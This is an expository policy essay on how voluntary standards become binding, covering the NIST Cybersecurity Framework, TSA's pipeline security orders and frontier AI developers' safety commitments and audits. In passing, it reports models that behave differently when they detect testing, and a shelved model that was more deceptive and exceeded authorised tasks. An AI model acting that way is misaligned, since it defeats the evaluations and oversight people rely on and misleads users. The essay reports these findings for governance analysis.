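# How voluntary technical standards come to change AI developer behaviour

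## What a voluntary standard is and how it can come to bind a company

A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that no law requires companies to follow when it comes out. Engineers have long used such standards for things like screw threads, and companies now also use them for factory safety and computer security. Most standards for managing AI risks are voluntary too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

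A company can announce that it follows a voluntary standard without changing what it does. Some years later, though, it may be unable to sell to a government, buy insurance or defend a lawsuit unless it has followed the standard. In AI, whether a standard changes what companies do matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

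### Who writes standards, and what they require

Some standards come from government bodies such as NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. Others come from international bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, or from industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded in 2023. Individual companies also publish rules for themselves.

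Companies often help write the standards that governments later hold them to. In Circular A-119 (1998), the White House budget office, OMB, encouraged US agencies to rely on standards from private consensus bodies and said those standards were often appropriate for procurement and regulation. In Europe, a committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the committee's members come largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but many lack the money or do not know that they can.

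What a standard requires affects how easily an outsider can check compliance. A process standard requires a way of working, such as having a risk policy, putting someone in charge of it and reviewing it every year. A control standard requires a specific safeguard, such as two-factor login. A result standard requires an outcome, such as passing a test. An outsider can check a control or a result fairly quickly, for example by trying to log in without a second factor. For a process standard, an outsider can confirm that the policy exists and that the reviews took place, but whether the policy ever changed a decision is a matter of judgement, and competent auditors may disagree about it.

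US Circular A-119, as the Defense Department's *Performance Specification Guide SD-15* quotes it, tells agencies to prefer performance standards, which specify results, to prescriptive ones where they reasonably can. Computer security has relied on specified controls; *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) pointed to a NIST catalogue of about 1,000 of them in 20 families and found no equivalent for AI at the time. Results are also harder to measure in AI than in most industries. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, so passing a laboratory test may not show how a model will behave in ordinary use.

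Standards schemes also differ in who checks compliance. Self-attestation is a company's own statement that it meets a standard, with no outside check. Third-party assessment is a check by a body independent of the company. Many schemes fall between the two. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, covers five areas of basic computer security: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and software updates. It has two levels. According to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the basic certificate is based on a verified self-assessment, while the "Plus" certificate adds independent testing of the organisation's systems.

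In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the company judging whether a model is safe to release is also racing to release it. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so even an outside audit of a frontier developer currently requires a good deal of trust in the company.

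### Three kinds of AI standard

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), or AI RMF, is for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST wrote it, as a 2020 act of Congress required, after three public workshops and two drafts. Its core consists of four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out the context and the risks), measure (analyse and track them) and manage (act on them). NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, and nearly all of the content concerns process. State legislators have since written the framework into statutes. NIST is now revising it, after a July 2025 White House plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

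ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December 2023, eleven months after the AI RMF, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation handles AI. Unlike with the AI RMF, a company can hire an outside body to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001 and then show the certificate to customers. The certificate covers the management system, so it does not mean that any particular model has passed a safety test.

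Safety frameworks are documents in which frontier developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these documents rely on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer adds specified safeguards. In the versions Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk, and OpenAI would halt further development of a "critical" one until specified safeguards were in place. NVIDIA's framework is mostly procedural, requiring more documentation and more senior approval as a model's risk score rises. Each developer sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the document, and developers vary in how well they keep these promises.

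None of these is a law, and not all have the same standing. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating voluntary frameworks, management-system standards and statutes as interchangeable.

### The four paths

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when no government steps in, industry self-regulation rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. It concludes that the verification measures it examined cannot work through voluntary governance alone. Ignoring a standard has more serious consequences when someone outside the company requires it for something the company needs, which can happen through procurement, insurance, litigation or regulation.

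In procurement, a buyer can write a standard into its contract, and a supplier that refuses loses the sale. A large buyer can also use a flow-down clause, a term that a supplier must impose on its own suppliers, to reach companies it never deals with directly. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech from October 2024, Clark, then the UK's cyber security minister, announced that Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest and other large banks would explore a bigger role for Cyber Essentials in vetting their suppliers. The buyer decides whether to send an assessor, ask for a certificate or take the supplier's word. How much pressure the requirement puts on a supplier depends on how much the supplier needs that buyer.

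Insurers may charge a company without the expected safeguards a higher premium, refuse to cover it, or add an exclusion, a term that removes a kind of loss from cover. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the example of commercial property owners in disaster-prone areas who installed new roofs and made other improvements to lower their premiums. Insurers check for safeguards when a company applies, often through a questionnaire, and may check much more thoroughly after a claim. Because they pay for the losses, they have a reason to care whether the company really has the safeguards it reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) states that a risk management standard is credible only if it reduces harm.

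When someone who has suffered harm sues a company for negligence, the court asks whether the company met the standard of care, the level of caution expected of a reasonable company. A published standard can serve as evidence of that level, and a company that ignored it may lose a defence and pay damages. Some legislatures also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it followed a named standard. A judge or jury checks the company's conduct using documents and witnesses that no customer would have access to, but only after the harm has happened. Brundage and colleagues note that the standard of care for deploying frontier AI is still unsettled, so a company cannot be sure which precautions a court will later expect. They argue that an independent audit would at least let the company document its care in advance.

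Regulation is the most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding. A legislature or regulator can order companies to follow a standard, or can make the standard the easiest way to meet a broader duty. The AI Act does the latter through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The standard remains formally voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it loses this presumption and has to prove compliance by other means. If it fails, it risks fines or exclusion from the market. A regulator or a legally authorised assessor checks compliance.

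Tomei and colleagues use a different classification, in which the market mechanisms are insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. Auditing is a way of checking, though, and it has little effect until a buyer, insurer, court or regulator attaches a consequence to the result. One mechanism can also strengthen another. Brundage and colleagues want governments that buy frontier AI to require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, so procurement would create demand for insurance.

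### Adoption, practice and harm

Someone who calls a standard effective may mean that companies adopted it on paper, that they changed what they do, or that less harm followed. A signature, published policy or certificate is enough to show adoption on paper. Showing a change in practice takes facts from inside the company, such as system settings, test records or a postponed launch, and some reason to think the company would not have done the same anyway. Less harm is the hardest to establish, and requires a consistent count of injuries, breaches or losses and an estimate of what the count would have been without the standard.

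Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice, where a company does not do what its policy says, from a gap between means and ends, where it follows the policy but still misses the goal. They consider the second more common and more consequential. Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, seem to have found a case of it. They matched Korean workplaces certified to ISO 45001, a workplace safety standard, with uncertified ones. The certified workplaces had better internal arrangements for safety, but their injuries and deaths did not differ significantly from those of the others. Joo and Baek point out that certification requires no particular level of safety performance and that the standard was still new.

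Concrete, checkable rules can improve compliance with a standard while making the standard less likely to achieve its goal. Wijen (2014) argues in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that where cause and effect are hard to see, uniform rules and strong incentives get companies to comply, but they also fit badly with varied circumstances and discourage companies from thinking about the goal. His argument is theoretical and his examples are environmental and social standards, but cause and effect are also hard to see in AI safety.

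The most common mistake in measuring harm is to compare adopters with everyone else. In her 2024 speech, Clark said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it, and offered this as proof that the scheme works. She gave no claim rates from before certification. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1%. Such a small, self-selected group may well have been careful about security before certification. Pye Tait Consulting asked current and former certificate holders to rate out of 10 how far they would have put each of the five controls in place without the scheme, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. The evaluators suggest that these organisations may have been "more predisposed" to security, though they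 also suspect some overconfidence in the answers.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters cannot by itself separate the effect of a standard from differences that would have existed anyway, which is known as the selection problem. The controls that a standard requires may still work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 analysis in which the Cyber Essentials controls dealt with 99% of 200 internet-based vulnerabilities. But that result does not show whether certification causes companies to install controls such as firewalls.

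Workplace safety is a useful example because researchers had accident records from before certification. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems, such as OHSAS 18001 (the forerunner of ISO 45001), with 12,297 similar workplaces that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was 15% lower three years after certification, but it had already been 14% lower two years before. Without the earlier figure, nearly all of the difference could have been credited to the certificate. Dyreborg and colleagues leave open that some workplaces improved while preparing for certification, in which case the standard had an effect before they were certified.

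Selection and a real effect can also coexist. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied the same standard in the United States and also found that safer workplaces tended to adopt it. They then matched certified sites with comparable uncertified ones and compared changes in their injury rates over time, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. They found that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20%. Differences between countries or in what each study counted as an accident may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies about the standard's effect.

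### Why frontier developers are an unusual target

Unlike the typical small company with a Cyber Essentials certificate, frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and help write the shared standards. If they find a text easy to meet, the reason may be their influence over it as much as their care. They are also much richer. Bengio and colleagues put AI developers' announced investments in data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company on that scale can walk away from a contract or bear losses that would ruin an ordinary firm. However, its wealth also makes it worth suing.

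Insurers price burglary cover from records of past burglaries, but the worst harms AI systems could cause, such as help with a biological weapon, have little or no loss record. Brundage and colleagues describe frontier AI risks as new, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised, and report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether. The lack of a record also makes it hard to tell whether a standard has reduced the danger, because a year without a catastrophe could be the result of a good standard or of luck under a useless one.

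Dyreborg and colleagues could compare 805 adopters with thousands of similar workplaces. There are only a dozen or so AI developers, and most have already published a framework, so there is also no real control group. Evidence about them has to come from looking at particular decisions, including what a company changed, when it changed it, and what it stood to lose by refusing.

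## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the pipeline security rules

Nine years before the AI RMF, NIST issued the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary framework of much the same design. It spread widely, and federal agencies then spent years trying to find out what companies did with it. By contrast, the government replaced voluntary guidelines for pipeline operators with orders after a ransomware attack in 2021.

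### From a failed bill to version 2.0

Congress first tried to make cybersecurity standards mandatory. The original Cybersecurity Act of 2012 would have let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set security requirements for the privately owned systems the country most depends on, such as power grids. After the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it, the sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered companies that followed them some protection from lawsuits. The revised bill still fell short of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate, in August 2012 and again in November.

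In February 2013, President Obama issued an executive order, which can direct federal agencies but cannot create new legal duties for private companies. The order directed NIST to lead the development of a voluntary framework built from industry standards and best practices, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NIST published version 1.0 in February 2014. That December, the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act gave NIST continuing responsibility for the framework, kept it voluntary and required GAO to review it.

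A president could at least order federal agencies to use the framework, and President Trump did so in May 2017. His Executive Order 13800 required agency heads to manage their cybersecurity risks with it and to file a risk report within 90 days. In version 2.0, released in February 2024, NIST widened the intended audience from critical infrastructure to organisations of every kind. It also added a "govern" function, which the AI RMF already had.

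### What it takes to "use" the framework

The core of the framework is a list of outcomes. Version 1.1, which NIST issued in 2018, groups them under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. GAO counts 23 categories and 108 subcategories beneath these functions. One subcategory is that an organisation analyses the suspicious events it detects to understand the attackers' targets and methods. NIST cites passages from more detailed standards next to each subcategory, as examples of how to achieve the outcome.

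A company applies the list by writing a current profile of the outcomes it achieves now and a target profile of the outcomes it wants to achieve. The framework also has four tiers (partial, risk informed, repeatable and adaptive) that describe how a company manages cybersecurity risk. Management is informal and reactive in the first tier and flexible and well informed in the fourth.

None of these parts sets a minimum. Each company writes its own target profile based on its goals, its legal duties and the risks it is willing to accept. A company in the "partial" tier is still using the framework. The detailed standards are only illustrations, and NIST does not certify anyone. A company could record that it rarely analyses intrusion alerts, accept the risk and set its target at the same level. It would then have used the framework without changing its security. A competitor might use the framework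 and rebuild its whole monitoring system. Both could truthfully tell a customer that they use the NIST framework. By contrast, to get a Cyber Essentials certificate, a company must at least state that it has a firewall.

NIST had good reasons for this design. The same document had to suit both a national bank and a small water utility, and the 2014 law called for a flexible and cost-effective approach. But the design makes the number of companies using the framework a poor guide to how many are secure.

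### What agencies could find out about uptake

NIST counted about 1.6 million downloads of the framework by October 2021. Volunteers and governments had translated it into at least seven languages. Downloads show interest but are weak evidence of use. To learn about actual use, GAO asked the nine federal agencies that lead on security for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

In 2018 GAO found that 12 of the 16 sectors had reviewed the framework and, where necessary, written guidance on how to adopt it, but that none had a measure of how many organisations had adopted it. In 2020 most of the agencies still had no method for measuring adoption. By the 2022 report, agencies had determined adoption among at least some organisations in three sectors, taken first steps in four, and not started in the other nine. They had identified security improvements from the framework in two sectors and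 taken first steps towards identifying them in three.

The 2022 report gives these results from the agencies' attempts to ask companies directly:

| Sector | Whom the agency asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 145 security experts at 77 companies | 59% of respondents used the framework together with an Energy Department model for rating security; 12% used only the framework and 23% only the model |
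| Information technology | Small and medium-sized businesses, of which 100 replied (late 2019) | 63 used the framework, alone or with other standards |
| Water | 264 utilities eligible for a voluntary assessment | 146 had adopted the framework |
| Transport | Organisations across the sector, with 857 responses (spring 2021) | Agencies had not finished the analysis by November 2021 |
| Food and agriculture | About 350 representatives of organisations | Too few replies to be useful |

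The figures for energy and information technology suggest that well over half of companies use the framework, but they probably overstate its use, because companies that answer a government survey about a security framework are likely to be more interested in security than those that ignore it. The samples are also tiny. Businesses in the information technology survey identified themselves with other sectors that DHS oversees as well, and although each of those sectors contains thousands of companies, none had more than 40 respondents.

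The best evidence of improvement comes from the water sector. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered utilities a free assessment, an action plan and two follow-ups. The 146 utilities that completed the process reported carrying out 38% of the framework's activities at the start and 50% at the end, a rise of 12 percentage points, which GAO reports as a relative increase of roughly 32%. These utilities had volunteered and reported their own progress. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the framework and how much from EPA's help. In the energy sector, where companies had no such help, 12 of 57 respondents reported better basic security practices from using the framework, and 11 reported better risk management.

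Besides water, agencies had determined adoption only in the defence industry and in the government's own facilities, where the government could demand an answer. The Defense Department found that about 95% of its contracts, excluding those for off-the-shelf products, included a clause requiring NIST's security controls for contractors. The clauses did not show that contractors complied, and the department's inspector general had found in 2019 that the department did not consistently track whether they did. For federal agencies, the 2017 order to use the framework also required reports. A year after the order, the White House budget office and DHS rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework. The order had not made most agencies secure within a year, but its reporting requirement had allowed the government to find this out.

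Elsewhere, the lead agencies had no such power. Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022) notes that they could get information from infrastructure operators only through surveys and industry groups. Treasury officials told GAO that they could not compel banks to reply. They also thought that financial companies concentrate on what regulators require, and so were unlikely to adopt the framework voluntarily.

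GAO has since turned to how the growing number of federal cybersecurity rules affects industry, in a series that includes *Cybersecurity Regulations*. The companies GAO consulted for the series complained mainly of overlap between the rules, and some said their security staff spent up to half their time on compliance.

### A common vocabulary

The framework did give people shared terms. Officials responsible for government facilities told GAO that it had helped establish a common language for cyber risk. The Energy Department matched its own security model to the framework, and a council of financial companies wrote a profile linking the framework's five functions to the regulations banks already had to follow. Some US states now give companies that follow the framework a defence in lawsuits over data breaches.

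The Cybersecurity Framework sets no minimum, which probably helped it spread. A regulator, a bank and the bank's software supplier can all sort their questions under "detect" and "respond" without first agreeing on how much detection is enough. Adopting the headings commits a company to very little. The same is true of the AI RMF, so a developer's announcement that it has "aligned" with it reveals little about the developer's practices.

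A shared vocabulary makes later rules easier to write. When a federal agency drafted permanent security rules for pipelines, it borrowed the NIST framework's functions and profiles and added a requirement that the government approve the result.

### Pipelines before and after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that TSA did not track who followed them, and that critics called the approach unenforceable and its results uneven. TSA was in much the same position as the agencies that GAO had questioned about the framework.

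On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, suffered a ransomware attack. The company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week, and parts of the region ran short of petrol. Colonial's chief executive told senators the following month that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. A company can use the Cybersecurity Framework and still leave out a specific safeguard such as two-factor login.

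TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) took effect on May 28, three weeks after the attack. It required operators of pipelines that TSA had designated as critical to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency for computer security. They also had to compare their practices with TSA's existing recommendations and report the gaps to the government, though following the recommendations remained voluntary.

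In July TSA went further and ordered operators to adopt specific protections, prepare contingency plans and test whether their existing practices worked. A federal oversight board ratified the order on August 17, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive*.

### Why operators objected, and what TSA changed

The July order was highly prescriptive, and operators said that it suited office computers better than pipelines. Industrial control systems run a pipeline's pumps and valves. Many of these systems are old, and they often have to work without interruption. Before installing a software update, an operator may have to test it and then wait for a planned shutdown, so a fixed deadline can create a safety risk. Operators also disliked that TSA had used its emergency power to skip the usual period of public comment.

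Some of them accepted regulation in principle. Denbow (2024), testifying to Congress for the American Gas Association, said that the association's board had passed a resolution in 2021 in favour of "reasonable" cybersecurity regulation. It wanted measures that were "attainable, sustainable, and auditable". A trade body that is sure to be regulated has an interest in sounding reasonable, but the objection to fixed technical measures had merit, and TSA largely accepted it.

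In July 2022 TSA reissued the order. TSA (2022) described the new version in terms of the security outcomes that operators had to achieve, and left more of the method to them. Operators had to separate their office networks from their control systems, so that the pipeline could keep running if attackers got into the office side. They also had to control access, monitor critical systems continuously and keep their software up to date. The change is clearest in the rule on updates. Dragos (2025), a company that sells security for industrial systems, summarises the latest version as requiring operators to apply updates according to their own documented, risk-based method.

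That resembles letting each company write its own target profile, except that the operator must submit its plan to TSA for approval, and TSA can then inspect whether the operator is following it. An operator that proposed to leave its monitoring as it was, like the company in the earlier example, would need TSA's approval.

Later versions added more checking. From 2023, operators had to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans every year, SecurityWeek reported. It also quoted a security specialist at Dragos, who welcomed the freedom to build on standards companies already used, including NIST's framework.

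PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* reproduces a January 2026 notice in which TSA estimated that the paperwork for these requirements takes about 100 operators a total of 80,231 hours a year. That is roughly 800 hours each, or 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. Approved plans and annual tests are much better evidence of changed practice than a survey answer, but they do not show that fewer attacks succeed. On that point, the Congressional Research Service reports only what TSA expects from a permanent rule, such as faster recovery because companies will have working backups.

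### The permanent rule

The 2021 directives were emergency measures that expired after a year, and TSA has kept the requirements in force by reissuing them. In November 2024 it proposed permanent rules to replace them. These would cover about 293 operators, including 115 in the pipeline industry and others that run railways, public transport and buses. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years.

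Under the proposal, pipeline operators and the higher-risk railways would compare their security every year with a target profile aligned with the Cybersecurity Framework. They would also need a plan naming the people responsible and the measures they would take, and a schedule of independent assessments. TSA could refuse to approve a programme and could fine operators that broke the rules. Livesay (2024), in *TSA official*, reported that operators' worries about how the government handles sensitive company information had shaped what they would have to submit.

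Public comment closed in February 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of June 2026 TSA had not issued a final rule, and it was unclear how the Trump administration's order to cut regulation would affect the rule. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three actions that TSA planned for the fiscal year, on driving licences, drones and the vetting of transport workers, but not the pipeline rule. DHS has not withdrawn the rule, but more than five years after Colonial, the duties still depend on temporary orders that a future administration could let lapse.

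### An incident and an agency with legal power

TSA could act within three weeks because Congress had given it the power to issue emergency security directives when it created the agency in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. For nearly twenty years, TSA had not used that power to impose cybersecurity rules on pipelines. The Colonial Pipeline attack gave it a reason to do so, and probably made it much harder for operators to argue that voluntary guidelines were enough.

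The government moved far more slowly where it needed a new law. In March 2022, ten months after Colonial, Congress passed an act requiring companies in all 16 critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents. The act left the details to CISA. The agency proposed a rule covering about 316,000 organisations, but missed its October 2025 deadline for finalising it and still had not done so by June 2026. The Coast Guard, which already had authority over port and ship security, completed a cybersecurity rule in January 2025, though companies have until July 2027 to submit their plans.

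Even a very serious incident does not always lead to binding rules. In 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several large US telephone companies. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that an existing wiretapping law obliged carriers to secure their networks, but under new leadership it withdrew the ruling that November. Nearly two years after the hack became known, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, proposed a joint group of government and industry representatives to write voluntary best practices for telecom companies (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

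## Safety commitments by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Leading AI developers have made three rounds of safety promises to governments since 2023. No law required the promises, and none carried a penalty for breaking it. They are the closest thing in AI to a test of how a voluntary standard affects developers when no buyer, insurer, court or regulator enforces it. Their effect is harder to isolate from 2026, when lawsuits, state laws and a share offering also put pressure on the companies.

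### What the companies promised

The Biden White House organised the first round of commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all eight in July 2023, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists what the companies agreed to do. They would red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make them misbehave, and share what they learned about dangers with governments and each other. They would protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such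 as early cancer detection.

The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Read literally, the commitments required nothing of a company that did not train a stronger model. The signatories intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

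The second round of commitments was more specific about dangerous models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more had joined by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The signatories, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their most capable models, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Their safety frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

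On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a third document with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses the title that Trump published, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the one-page text, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the signatories agreed the text, but neither company signed, although both had joined the two earlier rounds.

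Each signatory promised internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The staff in charge are to have enough authority to prevent models from hacking into computer systems. An independent external auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee is to review internal and external auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

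The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some that December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. Each company will write its own standard, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

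### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. They then searched each of the 16 companies' own public documents, dated up to the end of 2024, for evidence that the company had met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

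The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. No company met all 30 indicators.

The companies did best on commitments that required little of them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The eight companies that made audio or image models averaged 84% for marking AI-generated content. The average across all 16 was 92% because the other eight automatically got full marks.

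Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, and the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. Some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. However, at least one company disclosed enough to meet each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have revealed more without helping attackers.

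These scores measure what companies publish, so a company that protected its model weights well but said nothing about it would get a zero. The scoring could also be lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

It is also unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged under 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be the same selection problem as with Cyber Essentials. They recommend that companies report, six months after making such promises, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The five steps that the White House listed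 in December 2026 do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent and scores developers' safety practices in general. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used more varied outside testers. Overall, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all got failing grades. xAI and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier. The commitments can't be the main thing determining how signatories behave, since another signatory ranked near the top while these two failed.

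### Promises kept, kept late and rewritten

One promise from 2023 was to share information about risks with governments. OpenAI and Anthropic kept it in August 2024, when they signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, at NIST) direct access to their models for risk assessments. The agreements are better evidence than a policy document because a government body was a party to them. Wang and colleagues found no equivalent at the other 14 companies by the end of 2024.

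xAI kept its Seoul promise late. It published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The revised version came out in August. Other signatories did worse. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories still had none ten months after the deadline.

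Developers can also revise a commitment before it becomes inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. *Time* reported that the new version dropped the promise not to train a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

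Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the update to the company's policy as reflecting its current understanding of AI, and says the company always meant the policy to evolve. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. But competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment to pause. Such a commitment is most useful when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to rewrite it.

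Developers have also loosened other policies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. The companies had set the bans themselves, separately from the three rounds of commitments, and did not need any outside body's agreement to drop them.

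### A shelved model and outside assessors

The best evidence that developers' own standards can affect an expensive decision comes from OpenAI. On 28 September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

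OpenAI gave up a release in a very competitive market because of its own test results. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", Rugaber and colleagues reported. The sacrifice was limited, though. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). It also had a commercial reason to hold the earlier model back, since customers have little use for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

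A few weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders more access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff members would get access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

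In mid-November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

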